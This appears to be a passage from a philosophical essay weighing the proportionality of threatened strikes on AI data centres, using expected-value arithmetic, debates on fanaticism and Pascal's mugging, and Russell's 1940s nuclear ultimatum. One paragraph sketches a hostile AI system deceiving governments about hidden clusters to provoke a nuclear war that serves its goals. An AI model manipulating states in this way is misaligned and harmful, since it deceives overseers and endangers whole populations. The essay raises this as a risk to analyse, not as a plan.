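The added nuclear risk is easier to estimate when divided into the steps that would have to occur, because few people have a firm intuition about whether it is 2 per cent or 10. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a nuclear-armed state defies the threat and builds a prohibited data centre, and an 80 per cent chance that the coalition then carries out its strike. Suppose also that there is a 20 per cent chance that the state replies with nuclear weapons, and a 50 per cent chance that this grows into a full exchange. The added nuclear risk is then 0.3 ×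 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.4 per cent, or 120 million expected deaths. The policy would have to cut the AI risk by more than 1.5 percentage points to justify that risk.

Small disagreements about the four figures multiply into a large disagreement about the result. Someone who halves them all gets 0.15 per cent, while someone who raises them to 50, 90, 40 and 70 per cent gets 12.6 per cent, more than eighty times as much. Both could defend every one of their estimates. The chance of a nuclear reply is probably the hardest to estimate, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on defence planning, leaves open how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be.

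The steps are not independent either. A government that defies an open threat of war is more likely than most to retaliate, so the 20 per cent has to apply to defiant governments rather than to nuclear powers in general. The product also leaves out wars that start without a strike, such as when the host expects one and attacks first. The policy would have to stay in force for as long as anyone could build the technology. If the 2.4 per cent applied to each decade, the risk over thirty years would be about 7 per cent.

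The same steps give the expected deaths that the policy averts. This example assumes that the state's project would carry a 10 per cent chance of extinction, that nobody else is building anything similar, and that a strike would halve the risk. In the 70 per cent of cases where the state gives in, the whole risk disappears, which lowers the overall chance of extinction by seven percentage points. In the 24 per cent of cases where the coalition strikes, half of the risk disappears, which lowers the overall chance by another 1.2 points. The policy therefore averts 656 million expected deaths and adds 120 million. Most of the benefit, seven of the 8.2 points, comes from the state giving in to the threat.

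### How the other side might react

A pseudonymous critic on the Effective Altruism Forum attacked this part of the case soon after the TIME article appeared. The critic asked readers to imagine that Xi Jinping, convinced that AI endangered everyone, threatened an air strike on Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1 per cent, reasoning that American officials would suspect a bluff and expect any concession to bring further ultimatums from China and from other countries that had seen the tactic work.

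If only 1 per cent of threatened states gave in, the chance of a full nuclear exchange in the last example would rise to 7.9 per cent, or about 396 million expected deaths. The reduction in AI extinction risk would shrink to about four percentage points, nearly all of it from strikes, averting about 325 million expected deaths. The policy, which had passed by more than five to one, would now fail, even with the same estimate of how dangerous AI is.

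The imagined ultimatum is a hard case, though, because Xi demands that the United States give up something that China apparently keeps. Yudkowsky's treaty would bind all its members to the same halt, and a holdout would face both the United States and China, which would together control most of the world's supply of advanced chips. The critic replies that a nuclear-armed state that refuses to sign, and that diplomacy cannot move, is in the same position as Washington in the ultimatum. That is true of some states, but 1 per cent still looks too low for a country that would be giving up only what everyone else had already given up.

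The critic also expected the threatened country to hide its data centres and speed up its research, neglecting safety, in the hope that AI could defend it against nuclear weapons. In the example, if strikes removed only a fifth of the danger because half the hardware was underground, the policy would avert about 135 million expected deaths and add 396 million. If the rush made the surviving projects more dangerous than the original one, the policy could increase expected deaths from AI as well as from nuclear war.

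The critic also objects that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better options. Governments could spend billions or even trillions on making AI safe, impose sanctions, or cut off a country's chips and internet access. This is partly an objection about necessity, which this discussion assumes is met, but it also affects the expected-value comparison. If those measures had already brought the risk of extinction down from 40 per cent to 8, the strike policy could reduce it by at most 8 percentage points.

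The last objection is that a hostile AI system could exploit the policy. It would only need to persuade other governments that there were hidden clusters in Russia, much as false reports about weapons of mass destruction preceded the invasion of Iraq. A nuclear war would then achieve many of the system's goals, if the system could survive it. Survival would be difficult because an AI system needs electricity and spare parts, which people still supply. Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate worry. If one strike in five hit a building that held no prohibited cluster, a fifth of the danger the coalition accepted would have brought no benefit.

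Yudkowsky answers worries about escalation by arguing that clear commitments prevent miscalculation. That is a good answer when the danger comes from a government that thinks it can get away with building, but it does not help with one that believes the threat and refuses to give in. Staking the coalition's reputation on the threat makes defiance less likely, but it also makes it harder for the coalition to back down if a government defies it anyway.

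### What research on sabotage and preventive war adds

Most recent research on attacks against AI projects deals with states that fear one another more than they fear AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a plan that Dan Hendrycks had published earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. If only one state had superintelligence, it might be able to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces, so its rivals will threaten to sabotage any project that comes close. To make these threats orderly, states would announce what they will not tolerate, above all large numbers of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They would respond in graded steps, which could begin with cyberattacks and end, if nothing else worked, with attacks on data centres.

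Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame this policy for dangers that come from the race itself. They think escalation is unavoidable if no one cooperates. The comparison should therefore count only the nuclear risk the policy adds, which is the risk with the policy minus the risk without it. If rivals would soon be attacking one another's data centres anyway, an announced policy with clear limits might add very little risk, or even reduce it.

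They also say that threatening sabotage can be "a proportionate and justifiable response" to a rival's bid for complete power. They do not compare the harms on each side. They seem to mean that the threat answers a wrong of similar gravity, which is closer to the old requirement of equivalence than to the quantitative test. Sabotage has one clear advantage over the strike policy, which is that it can work even if the victim never learns who did it, so the attacker may escape retaliation.

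A group at RAND led by Iskander Rehman objected that a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival wreck it. If so, the state has little reason to halt and is likely to defy a threat of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even when it fails to stop a project, because the state must spend heavily on protection and has a reason to choose less provocative methods. Both effects would slow the project, but a well-protected data centre is also harder to destroy, so strikes would achieve less.

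In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways in which pressure for preventive war over AI could build and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. That weakens the argument that the strikes would happen anyway, and it means that a strike policy would itself create most of the nuclear risk under it. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If the coalition's members led the world in AI, a target would have good reason to suspect them of this motive. Under Hurka's account, they also could not count preserving their lead as a benefit.

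In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the three researchers think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

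Such doubts would make a threat less believable. If the chance that the coalition carries out its strike fell from 80 per cent to 20, and the chance of defiance rose from 30 per cent to 80 as a result, the nuclear risk in the example would fall by a third, to 1.6 per cent. But the number of AI deaths averted would fall by two thirds. A half-hearted policy therefore carries less nuclear risk than a firm one, but averts fewer AI deaths relative to that risk.

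The target may see the threat differently from the coalition. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure countries that fear it would use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. Such countries might risk nuclear war to prevent that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that preventive war is particularly plausible when a state's rivals cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate it.

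Patell and Guest explain why such promises are hard to believe. A state that would gain enormously from breaking its word later can easily accept the sacrifices of behaving well now, and even a sincere government may be replaced by an aggressive one. Where possible, they prefer measures that make domination difficult or impossible to measures that only signal good intentions. This suggests that a coalition that wanted fewer states to defy it would achieve more by halting its own AI work under foreign inspection than by any statement of its peaceful aims. They add that a worried state may need only partial reassurance, because it cannot be sure that AI would give anyone the power to dominate.

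A threat of force may be necessary even if governments understand the danger and don't want to kill their own people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a mathematical model of a race to show why. Two players compete for a prize that only the first to deploy can win, and a failure ruins both of them, whoever causes it. In a simplified version, the chance of ruin is 20 per cent, the prize is worth 100 and the loss from ruin is 1,000. A player who deploys first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. A player who lets the rival go first faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, and can expect −200. Deploying first is therefore the better choice, though the player would do better still if neither deployed.

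Doubling the loss from ruin changes the two results to −320 and −400, but they still differ by 80. The loss from ruin cancels out, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter either player. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. The model's remedies are to make the deploying player bear a large private loss and to share the prize with the loser.

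The result depends on the rival being about to deploy. Under a treaty that the leading states obey, a holdout that waits does not suffer the catastrophe, so it should wait, because building has an expected value of −120 and waiting has one of 0. Tan notes that mutual restraint is also stable in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which starts before the race, when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. But all this requires the holdout to believe the danger is large. If it puts the chance of ruin at 2 per cent, it can expect a gain of 78 and will build. The coalition would need its threat mainly for governments that think the danger is small, which are also the most likely to regard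 a strike as unprovoked aggression.

Some proposals try to avoid threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes without restricting the pace of progress. These are sensible ways to make war between states less likely, but anyone who accepts the argument for AI extinction risk will reply that resilience against a rival's weapons offers little protection from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

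### Bertrand Russell and the Soviet bomb

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made an argument of the same form in the 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs. He thought that the Soviet Union would soon build its own and that a ruinous war would eventually follow. According to *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994), he wanted the West to demand that Moscow accept international control of atomic energy, and to threaten war if it refused. In December 1947 he told a London audience that he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce", and that if it did not, the world might survive the resulting war, provided the war came soon.

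Russell's argument contains every part of the comparison. He thought waiting was very dangerous. In October 1947 NZPA, a New Zealand news agency, reported his warning that a war between two nuclear powers would leave western Europe as little more than a site for military outposts. He thought the threat would probably work, so he considered the added risk of war low. He also expected an early war to be short and one-sided, which lowered his estimate of the deaths it would cause.

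Scholars disagree about what to call Russell's proposal. In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, Lackey holds that Russell called for preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues in his defense that he proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war, unlike the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once. Perkins accepts the term "preventive war" but thinks it matters morally whether the person making the threat expects the other side to yield.

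Russell began to doubt that expectation after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in early 1948. In May he wrote privately to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," but he still endorsed the threat. Perkins calls this version harsh and perhaps indefensible. It also shows how such arguments can go wrong. Defiance had gone from unlikely to likely, which should have greatly increased the expected harm, yet Russell's conclusion stayed the same. This was one letter, though, and his public statements that year were more cautious.

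The American diplomat George Kennan explained in 1947 why threats of this sort might fail. He wrote that public threats can put a government that cares about its prestige "in a position where it cannot afford to yield", even when yielding would be sensible. He advised making demands in a form that let Moscow comply without humiliation. Yudkowsky's idea of announcing the strike policy as clearly as possible would prevent misunderstanding, but making the threat public can also make it impossible for the other government to give in.

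Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's hope for a world government, proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, going ahead without it while letting it join later. A similar AI treaty would bind its members and leave holdouts alone. Einstein's plan could work with one large state outside it for decades, but a treaty on superintelligence could not if a single successful project were enough to kill everyone. This is the best reason to think that the strike policy needs force even though Einstein's plan did not.

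The West never issued Russell's ultimatum, and although the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the two sides have not fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since. In 1948 Russell had described the choice as a war soon, a worse war later, or submission. Perkins points out that he underestimated a fourth possibility, peaceful coexistence, although he had suggested something close to it in 1945, when he described an American-led alliance much like NATO. Because he treated disaster as nearly inevitable without the threat, he credited the threat with preventing a war that never came even without it. Advocates of the strike policy could be making the same mistake if they have overlooked some way people might live safely alongside advanced AI.

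But the absence of a war is weaker evidence against Russell than it looks. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for those 77 years would still have been 46 per cent, and the Cuban missile crisis suggests that the danger was real. His error also shows little about whether AI is dangerous, since that depends on how the systems work. And no one knows whether Stalin would have yielded.

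Russell's case was easier than Yudkowsky's in one important respect, because the Soviet Union, which he wanted to threaten, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons until 1949. He did not become a pacifist immediately after that, but by 1954, when both sides had the hydrogen bomb, he had given up the idea of threatening Moscow and was helping to lead the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons.

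## The fanaticism objection

The comparison so far has counted only people alive today. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to think that this omits most of what would be lost in extinction. He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, so the survivors of the first war could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

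Parfit noted that people could agree with him for different reasons. Utilitarians would regret the loss of future happiness, while others might care more about the loss of future art, science and moral progress. The second reason helps the coalition because it doesn't depend on harm to people who never exist.

### The test when the future counts

A rough figure shows how far the future could outweigh the present. If the population stayed at 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year. Over a billion years that makes 10¹⁷ people, more than 12 million for everyone now alive. Extinction by AI would prevent all of these lives, but a nuclear war would do so only if it ended humanity. Next to numbers of this size, the deaths of people now alive are too few to affect the result, and the comparison of expected values reduces to:

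risk reduction > added nuclear risk × chance that a nuclear war ends humanity

Suppose a nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. A policy that cut AI extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point could then add up to 10 percentage points of nuclear-war risk without raising the total risk of extinction. If it added 9 points, and the war killed 5 billion people, it would add 450 million expected deaths among the living and avert 8 million. The policy would fail by more than fifty to one if only the living count, but it would pass if future generations also count, because it slightly lowers that total.

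Other policies that failed when only present deaths counted now pass. The weaker policy described earlier, which cuts AI risk by half a point and adds two points of nuclear risk, passes unless a nuclear war has at least a 25 per cent chance of ending humanity. Even the case in which only 1 per cent of threatened states give in also passes, unless that chance is above about one half.

The chance that a nuclear war ends humanity therefore matters. If that chance is one in fifteen, as the nuclear experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament imply, the same 0.1-point reduction in AI extinction risk could justify only 1.5 percentage points of added nuclear-war risk, compared with 5 points at the superforecasters' one in fifty. The chance should also include wars whose survivors never rebuild, since those would also destroy much of humanity's future.

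The test assumes that the future would be worth having. Roger Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, considers the value of the planet's continued existence an open question, given the amount of suffering on it. If the future held more misery than happiness, extinction would count as a gain under the test. Few people would accept that conclusion, but it shows how much the test's result depends on a guess about lives millions of years away.

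### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Accepting hundreds of millions of expected deaths for a tenth of a percentage point strikes many people as fanatical. Philosophers give the word a precise meaning. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines fanaticism as the claim that any chance above zero, however small, is better than a guaranteed finite amount of value, however large, if the possible prize is large enough, though still finite. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit. If the guaranteed good is worth 1,000 and the chance is one in a trillion, any prize worth more than 1,000 trillion is the better option.

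Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, adds a negative form of fanaticism. He imagines that Kayla has a cough, probably from allergies, and skips her mother's birthday in case it is COVID-19 and she infects her grandfather. Her choice seems sensible. Negative fanaticism holds that accepting a certain loss to avoid a possible disaster remains worthwhile however small the chance of disaster, provided the disaster is bad enough. The strike policy is closer to Kayla's choice than to a gamble for a prize, because the coalition accepts one harm to make a worse one less likely.

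*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the best-known illustration. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times its value the next day. Pascal refuses because he thinks larger promises are less likely to be kept. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and Pascal concedes one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has them and will keep his word. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

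The mugger stresses that his powers are finite, so Pascal cannot blame the paradoxes of infinity. Pascal might do better to reply that another stranger could just as easily reward him for keeping the wallet, so the far-fetched prizes cancel out. That reply is harder to use when real evidence favors one outcome. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. There, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and argues from the minute chance that an everyday action could affect the fate of humanity.

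Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, sixteen years before he proposed the strikes. Research on human extinction had already produced numbers like the mugger's. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes a later passage in which Bostrom estimates that future civilisation could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct and considers a cut in extinction risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". Multiplying these figures gives 10³⁰ expected lives. Tarsney thinks even hardened utilitarians may find such conclusions troubling.

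### Arguments for accepting fanaticism

It is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something else that looks wrong. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further exchange again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life.

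Someone who accepts every exchange is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, which is nearly the same as being fanatical in Wilkinson's sense. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because they turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity looks worse in another of their examples. A machine has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer changes it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives the other 1 per cent. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such steps, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and in the other 1 per cent of working cases it saves nobody. Each step seems clearly worth taking. Yet a timid theory may rank the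 last machine no higher than the first, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a timid person's choices must depend on distant events that those choices don't affect. In some cases, a timid theory would not rank creating many happy lives above a trillion times smaller chance of creating a trillion times fewer, just because other happy lives might exist in a galaxy that nobody here can reach.

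Wilkinson defends fanaticism directly. He starts with a donor who can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist in the far future. He admits that his intuition favours the bednets, but he doesn't trust it. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. People who cannot feel the difference between those two probabilities are poor judges of bets at one in a trillion. This is a fair reason to distrust intuition about such bets, but it isn't a reason to take them.

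One of Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism concerns what a donor could learn. Suppose the donor doesn't know how much good and bad there was in ancient India, and that this uncertainty is spread widely enough in both directions. Once that unknown value is included in the total, the risky donation can have at least as good a chance as the safe one of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching some. That seems to make the risky donation better. Yet a donor who rejects fanaticism would choose the bednets after learning exactly how much good there was in ancient India, whatever the amount. Wilkinson finds it irrational for the donor to know they would prefer the bednets whatever they learned, but not prefer them now.

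### Russell's reply

Jeffrey Russell finds neither the argument from distant galaxies nor the argument from ancient India persuasive. The first seems to depend on a general principle he calls separability, that what happens in places we cannot affect should not change which of our options is better. He shows that this principle fails when the number of lives at stake has no upper limit.

In Russell's example, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates two happy lives if that happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each outcome has one life fewer, so W is better than either. By separability, running W here and W again in a distant galaxy must be better than running X here and Y there. Russell then links the lotteries with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates a single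 life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Each keeps its original probabilities, but together they now always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, even though separability implies that the two copies of W are better.

This does not refute fanaticism, because Russell finds that a weaker principle, limited to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism. He thinks the weaker principle is much less appealing than the original, and that theories with a limit on value can keep some of the elegant general rules that fanatics must abandon. He takes no position on which view is true. A government deciding whether to strike could hardly claim that decision theory requires or forbids fanaticism.

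### Ignoring small chances or limiting value

Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed ignoring outcomes whose probabilities fall below some threshold, an idea that Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Pascal could then keep his wallet. (Wilkinson points out that the version Smith prefers lowers the threshold when there are finitely many outcomes, so it does not actually exclude fanaticism.)

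One difficulty with ignoring improbable outcomes is that anyone can make an outcome less probable by describing it in more detail. A coalition could divide "nuclear war" into millions of possible wars, each with its own targets and times, and then ignore every one of them. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. But under their rule, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold would still be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

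Parfit objected that small chances add up. If nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily chance that a component would fail catastrophically, and there were many reactors with many such components, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon. Likewise, if each of a thousand strikes lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, a government that ignored each reduction would overlook a total reduction of about one percentage point.

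Another way to avoid fanaticism is to cap the value of an outcome or its weight in a decision. This would change the long-term test considerably. The table assumes a 0.1-point cut in AI risk, a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, and a 1 per cent chance that the war kills everyone instead.

| Most that future generations can count for | Added nuclear risk that the cut could justify |
|---|---|
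| Nothing | 0.16 points |
| As much as everyone now alive | 0.3 points |
| 10 times as much | 1.5 points |
| 100 times as much | 6.2 points |
| No limit | 10 points |

If the badness of extinction were capped at ten times the badness of everyone now alive dying, extinction would still count as far worse than 8 billion deaths, but the cap would rule out most of the nuclear risk that the uncapped version allows. But it is hard to justify a cap of ten times rather than a hundred.

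Limits on value also have odd consequences when value is already close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a coin toss. On heads, the first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives 10⁸⁰. On tails, the first gives an hour of misery and the second gives an hour and one second. If 10¹⁰ years is already close to the limit, the first bet is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs nearly 10⁸⁰ additional happy years. And if the universe already contained enough happy civilisations to bring its total value near the limit, human extinction would hardly matter.

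Tarsney's alternative does not require a complete ranking of options. On his view, as Russell describes it, one option is better than another only if it has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Many long-shot bets are then neither better nor worse than the safe option. This removes the duty to gamble, but a coalition often could not use the view to determine whether its strike was proportionate.

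### Whether a strike is a bet on a tiny chance

Supporters of the strike policy can accept all of this and reply that it does not apply to them, because their estimates of the danger from AI mostly range from a few per cent to near certainty. An essay in the Oxford Political Review (2019) made this reply to the philosopher Peter Singer, who had called the chances of such disasters relatively small. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* page compares the case for work on such dangers to the case for voting. Few people call voters fanatical, even though Parfit cited an estimate that a vote in a large, closely fought American state has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding a presidential election.

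That reply uses the total risk, but the test depends on how much the action reduces that risk. A coalition that destroys one data centre out of fifty might lower the chance of extinction by very little. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on the same distinction between the size of a danger and the effect of one action on it. Still, a policy that stopped most governments from building such systems would have more than a tiny chance of preventing extinction. A reduction of half a percentage point is 500 times the one-in-100,000 probability that Beckstead and Thomas use to illustrate a threshold.

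Much of the discomfort with the long-term test comes from the weight it gives to future people, rather than from its treatment of small probabilities. If a nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, the test permits a policy that is certain to start one, provided the policy cuts the AI risk by more than one percentage point. No sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude a reduction that large, so a threshold would not satisfy people who find this verdict monstrous, but a limit on the value of the future might. Tiny probabilities do become decisive when the survivors of the war are certain to recover. With 10¹⁷ future lives at stake, a one in 20 million cut in extinction risk would then outweigh the certain deaths of 5 billion people.

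Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on counting future generations, because a large enough cut in AI risk passes the proportionality test even if we count only the deaths of people alive today, as the stronger policy did earlier. The fanaticism objection applies to supporters who expect a much smaller reduction and rely on future generations to pass the test.

### When the same reasoning forbids a strike

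A nuclear war could also end humanity, so concern for the future can count against the strike. In an essay on nuclear deterrence, McMahan (1986) criticised the Cold War question of whether it was better to be "red or dead" as too narrow. He thought perhaps its most important flaw was that it ignored the effects of nuclear war on future generations.

In the earlier four-step example, the strike policy added 2.4 points of nuclear-war risk. If one nuclear war in fifteen ended humanity, the policy would add 0.16 points of extinction risk. A policy that lowered the AI risk by only 0.1 points would make extinction more likely overall, and someone who cared only about the distant future would have to oppose it.

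Delay is worth even less on this view than it was when only present deaths and years of life counted. A strike that only postpones the same extinction by two years adds two years to a future that might have lasted a billion, while a war that ended humanity would destroy all of that future. So the coalition would have to argue that researchers could use the two years to make AI safe. The exception is when extinction by AI is almost certain anyway, because there would then be little future for a nuclear war to destroy.

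A rule of ignoring small chances is meant to prevent fanaticism, but it could make the strike look safer than it is. If a nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity, a strike that raises the risk of nuclear war by 2.4 percentage points adds about one chance in 4,000 of extinction. A government that ignored every chance below one in 1,000 would leave that out but still count a half-percentage-point cut in the AI risk.

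### Astronomical stakes and atrocity

Some critics worry less about the arithmetic than about how people might use it. In *The Hinge of History*, Peter Singer (2021; republished by Common Dreams, 2021) warned that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" and justify almost anything that improves the odds of survival, a point he credited to the writer Phil Torres. He recalled that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis used the goal of a "Thousand-Year Reich" in the same way. Singer did not suggest that anyone now making the argument would condone atrocities, but added that Marx had never imagined a regime terrorising people in his name.

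The comparison with Stalin gives us reason to distrust leaders who claim to know that a particular killing will bring about an enormous future good. Such a claim is very hard to check, and the larger the promised good, the less evidence a leader seems to need to justify the killing. But the comparison doesn't show that future people count for little. Stalin's beliefs about history were false, and a true belief about extinction might justify sacrifices that his did not.

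Singer advised choosing ways to reduce extinction risk that also help people now and in the near future, such as helping them escape poverty and get an education, which would be good even if this century turned out not to be decisive. The Prindle Institute (2022) makes much the same point in response to the charge that longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority, leads to fanaticism. The strike policy does badly by this standard. If the AI system was harmless, the raid killed people and risked a nuclear war without any benefit. A treaty with inspections would waste some money and slow down useful research, which is a much smaller mistake.

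Longtermists often reply that they do not believe the end justifies every means. They can accept side constraints, which are moral rules that forbid certain acts, such as murdering innocent people, even when breaking the rule would do more good. Such a constraint would clearly rule out massacring a population to stop its engineers. It would less clearly rule out the strike, because the coalition aims at a building and the enemy would choose whether to launch nuclear weapons. A rule against imposing any risk of death on the innocent would forbid the strike, but it would also forbid driving. Many philosophers therefore let constraints give way when enough is at stake, and 10¹⁷ lives would exceed almost any limit they set.

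The other reply appeals to moral uncertainty. A government that is unsure which moral theory is true might give some weight to each, so that no single theory determines every choice. Whether this works depends on how it combines them. Suppose a government has 99 per cent confidence in a theory on which the strike scores −100, and 1 per cent in one that counts future generations and on which the strike scores +1,000,000. Doing nothing scores zero on both. Averaging the strike's scores by confidence gives about +9,900, so a theory the government hardly believes determines the result. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) identifies this as a general fault of averaging. In its own example, the theory that determines the result is a strict moral code held with only 1 per cent confidence, so averaging could also block a strike if the strike scored low enough under such a code.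 Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles moral uncertainty by expected utility, and has any confidence in a reckless theory, must become reckless too.

The 2023 paper finds that choosing the option with the highest median score avoids the problem completely. The median score for the strike is −100, so the government would not attack. But the median is unaffected by how strongly the minority view condemns an act. If the government were 51 per cent confident in a theory that mildly favoured the strike and 49 per cent confident in one that condemned it as mass murder, the median rule would require it to attack.

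## Choosing without reliable probabilities

Every calculation so far has assigned numbers to the risk reduction and the added nuclear risk, although no one has surveyed experts about either. A government could treat its best guesses as measurements and calculate as before. If it admits that the evidence doesn't support any particular numbers, it needs some other way to judge whether a strike is proportionate.

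### Ranges of probability

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* quotes the economist Frank Knight, who argued in 1921 that uncertainty is radically different from measurable risk. A roulette player faces risk, because they can calculate how often the ball will land on red. A coalition wondering how Beijing would react to a missile strike on a data centre faces uncertainty, because it can list the likely reactions but has no record of how often each one follows.

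Deep uncertainty means that the evidence does not support any single set of probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes a definition that covers both cases where people can name several plausible outcomes but cannot rank them by likelihood, and cases where they know only that they do not know. The nuclear danger is the first kind. The AI danger may be closer to the second, since nobody has a complete list of the things a superintelligence might do.

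People who cannot give one probability can often still give a range. Philosophers sometimes picture the range as a committee whose members each hold definite numbers compatible with the evidence. Suppose the evidence allows that a policy of threatening strikes would reduce the risk of AI extinction by anywhere between −1 and 10 percentage points, and add between 0.1 and 5 points of nuclear risk. The reduction could be negative because the threat might mostly drive AI projects underground and make them more reckless. Suppose also that extinction would kill 8 billion people and nuclear war 5 billion. On the numbers most favourable to the policy, it averts 800 million expected deaths from AI (0.10 × 8 billion) and adds 5 million from nuclear war (0.001 × 5 billion), for a net 795 million averted. On the least favourable numbers, it adds 80 million expected deaths from AI (0.01 × 8 billion) and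 250 million from nuclear war (0.05 × 5 billion), for a total of 330 million.

The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate policy, advised governments in this position to make their best guess and keep maximising expected value. A coalition that guessed the middle of both ranges would expect a strike to avert about 233 million deaths, so it would strike. The main worry about this advice, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, is that a policy can be best on a government's best guess but catastrophic on other estimates that fit the evidence equally well. The middle of a range is also a poor guess when the ends are arbitrary. If the top of the range for risk reduction were 3 percentage points instead of 10, a strike would add about 48 million expected deaths by the same method.

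A more permissive rule allows any option that at least one member of the committee would choose. It permits both striking and holding back. But a proportionality test is supposed to restrain governments, and this rule would let a coalition attack even if only one committee member favored it.

### What the decision rules recommend

Maximin, the oldest rule that needs no probabilities, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with a case from Sven Ove Hansson about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, prove unnecessary, or fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to the animals −5, the worst result of treating the lake is −17, because the lake dies and the animals are harmed too. The worst result of doing nothing is −12,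 so doing nothing is the maximin choice.

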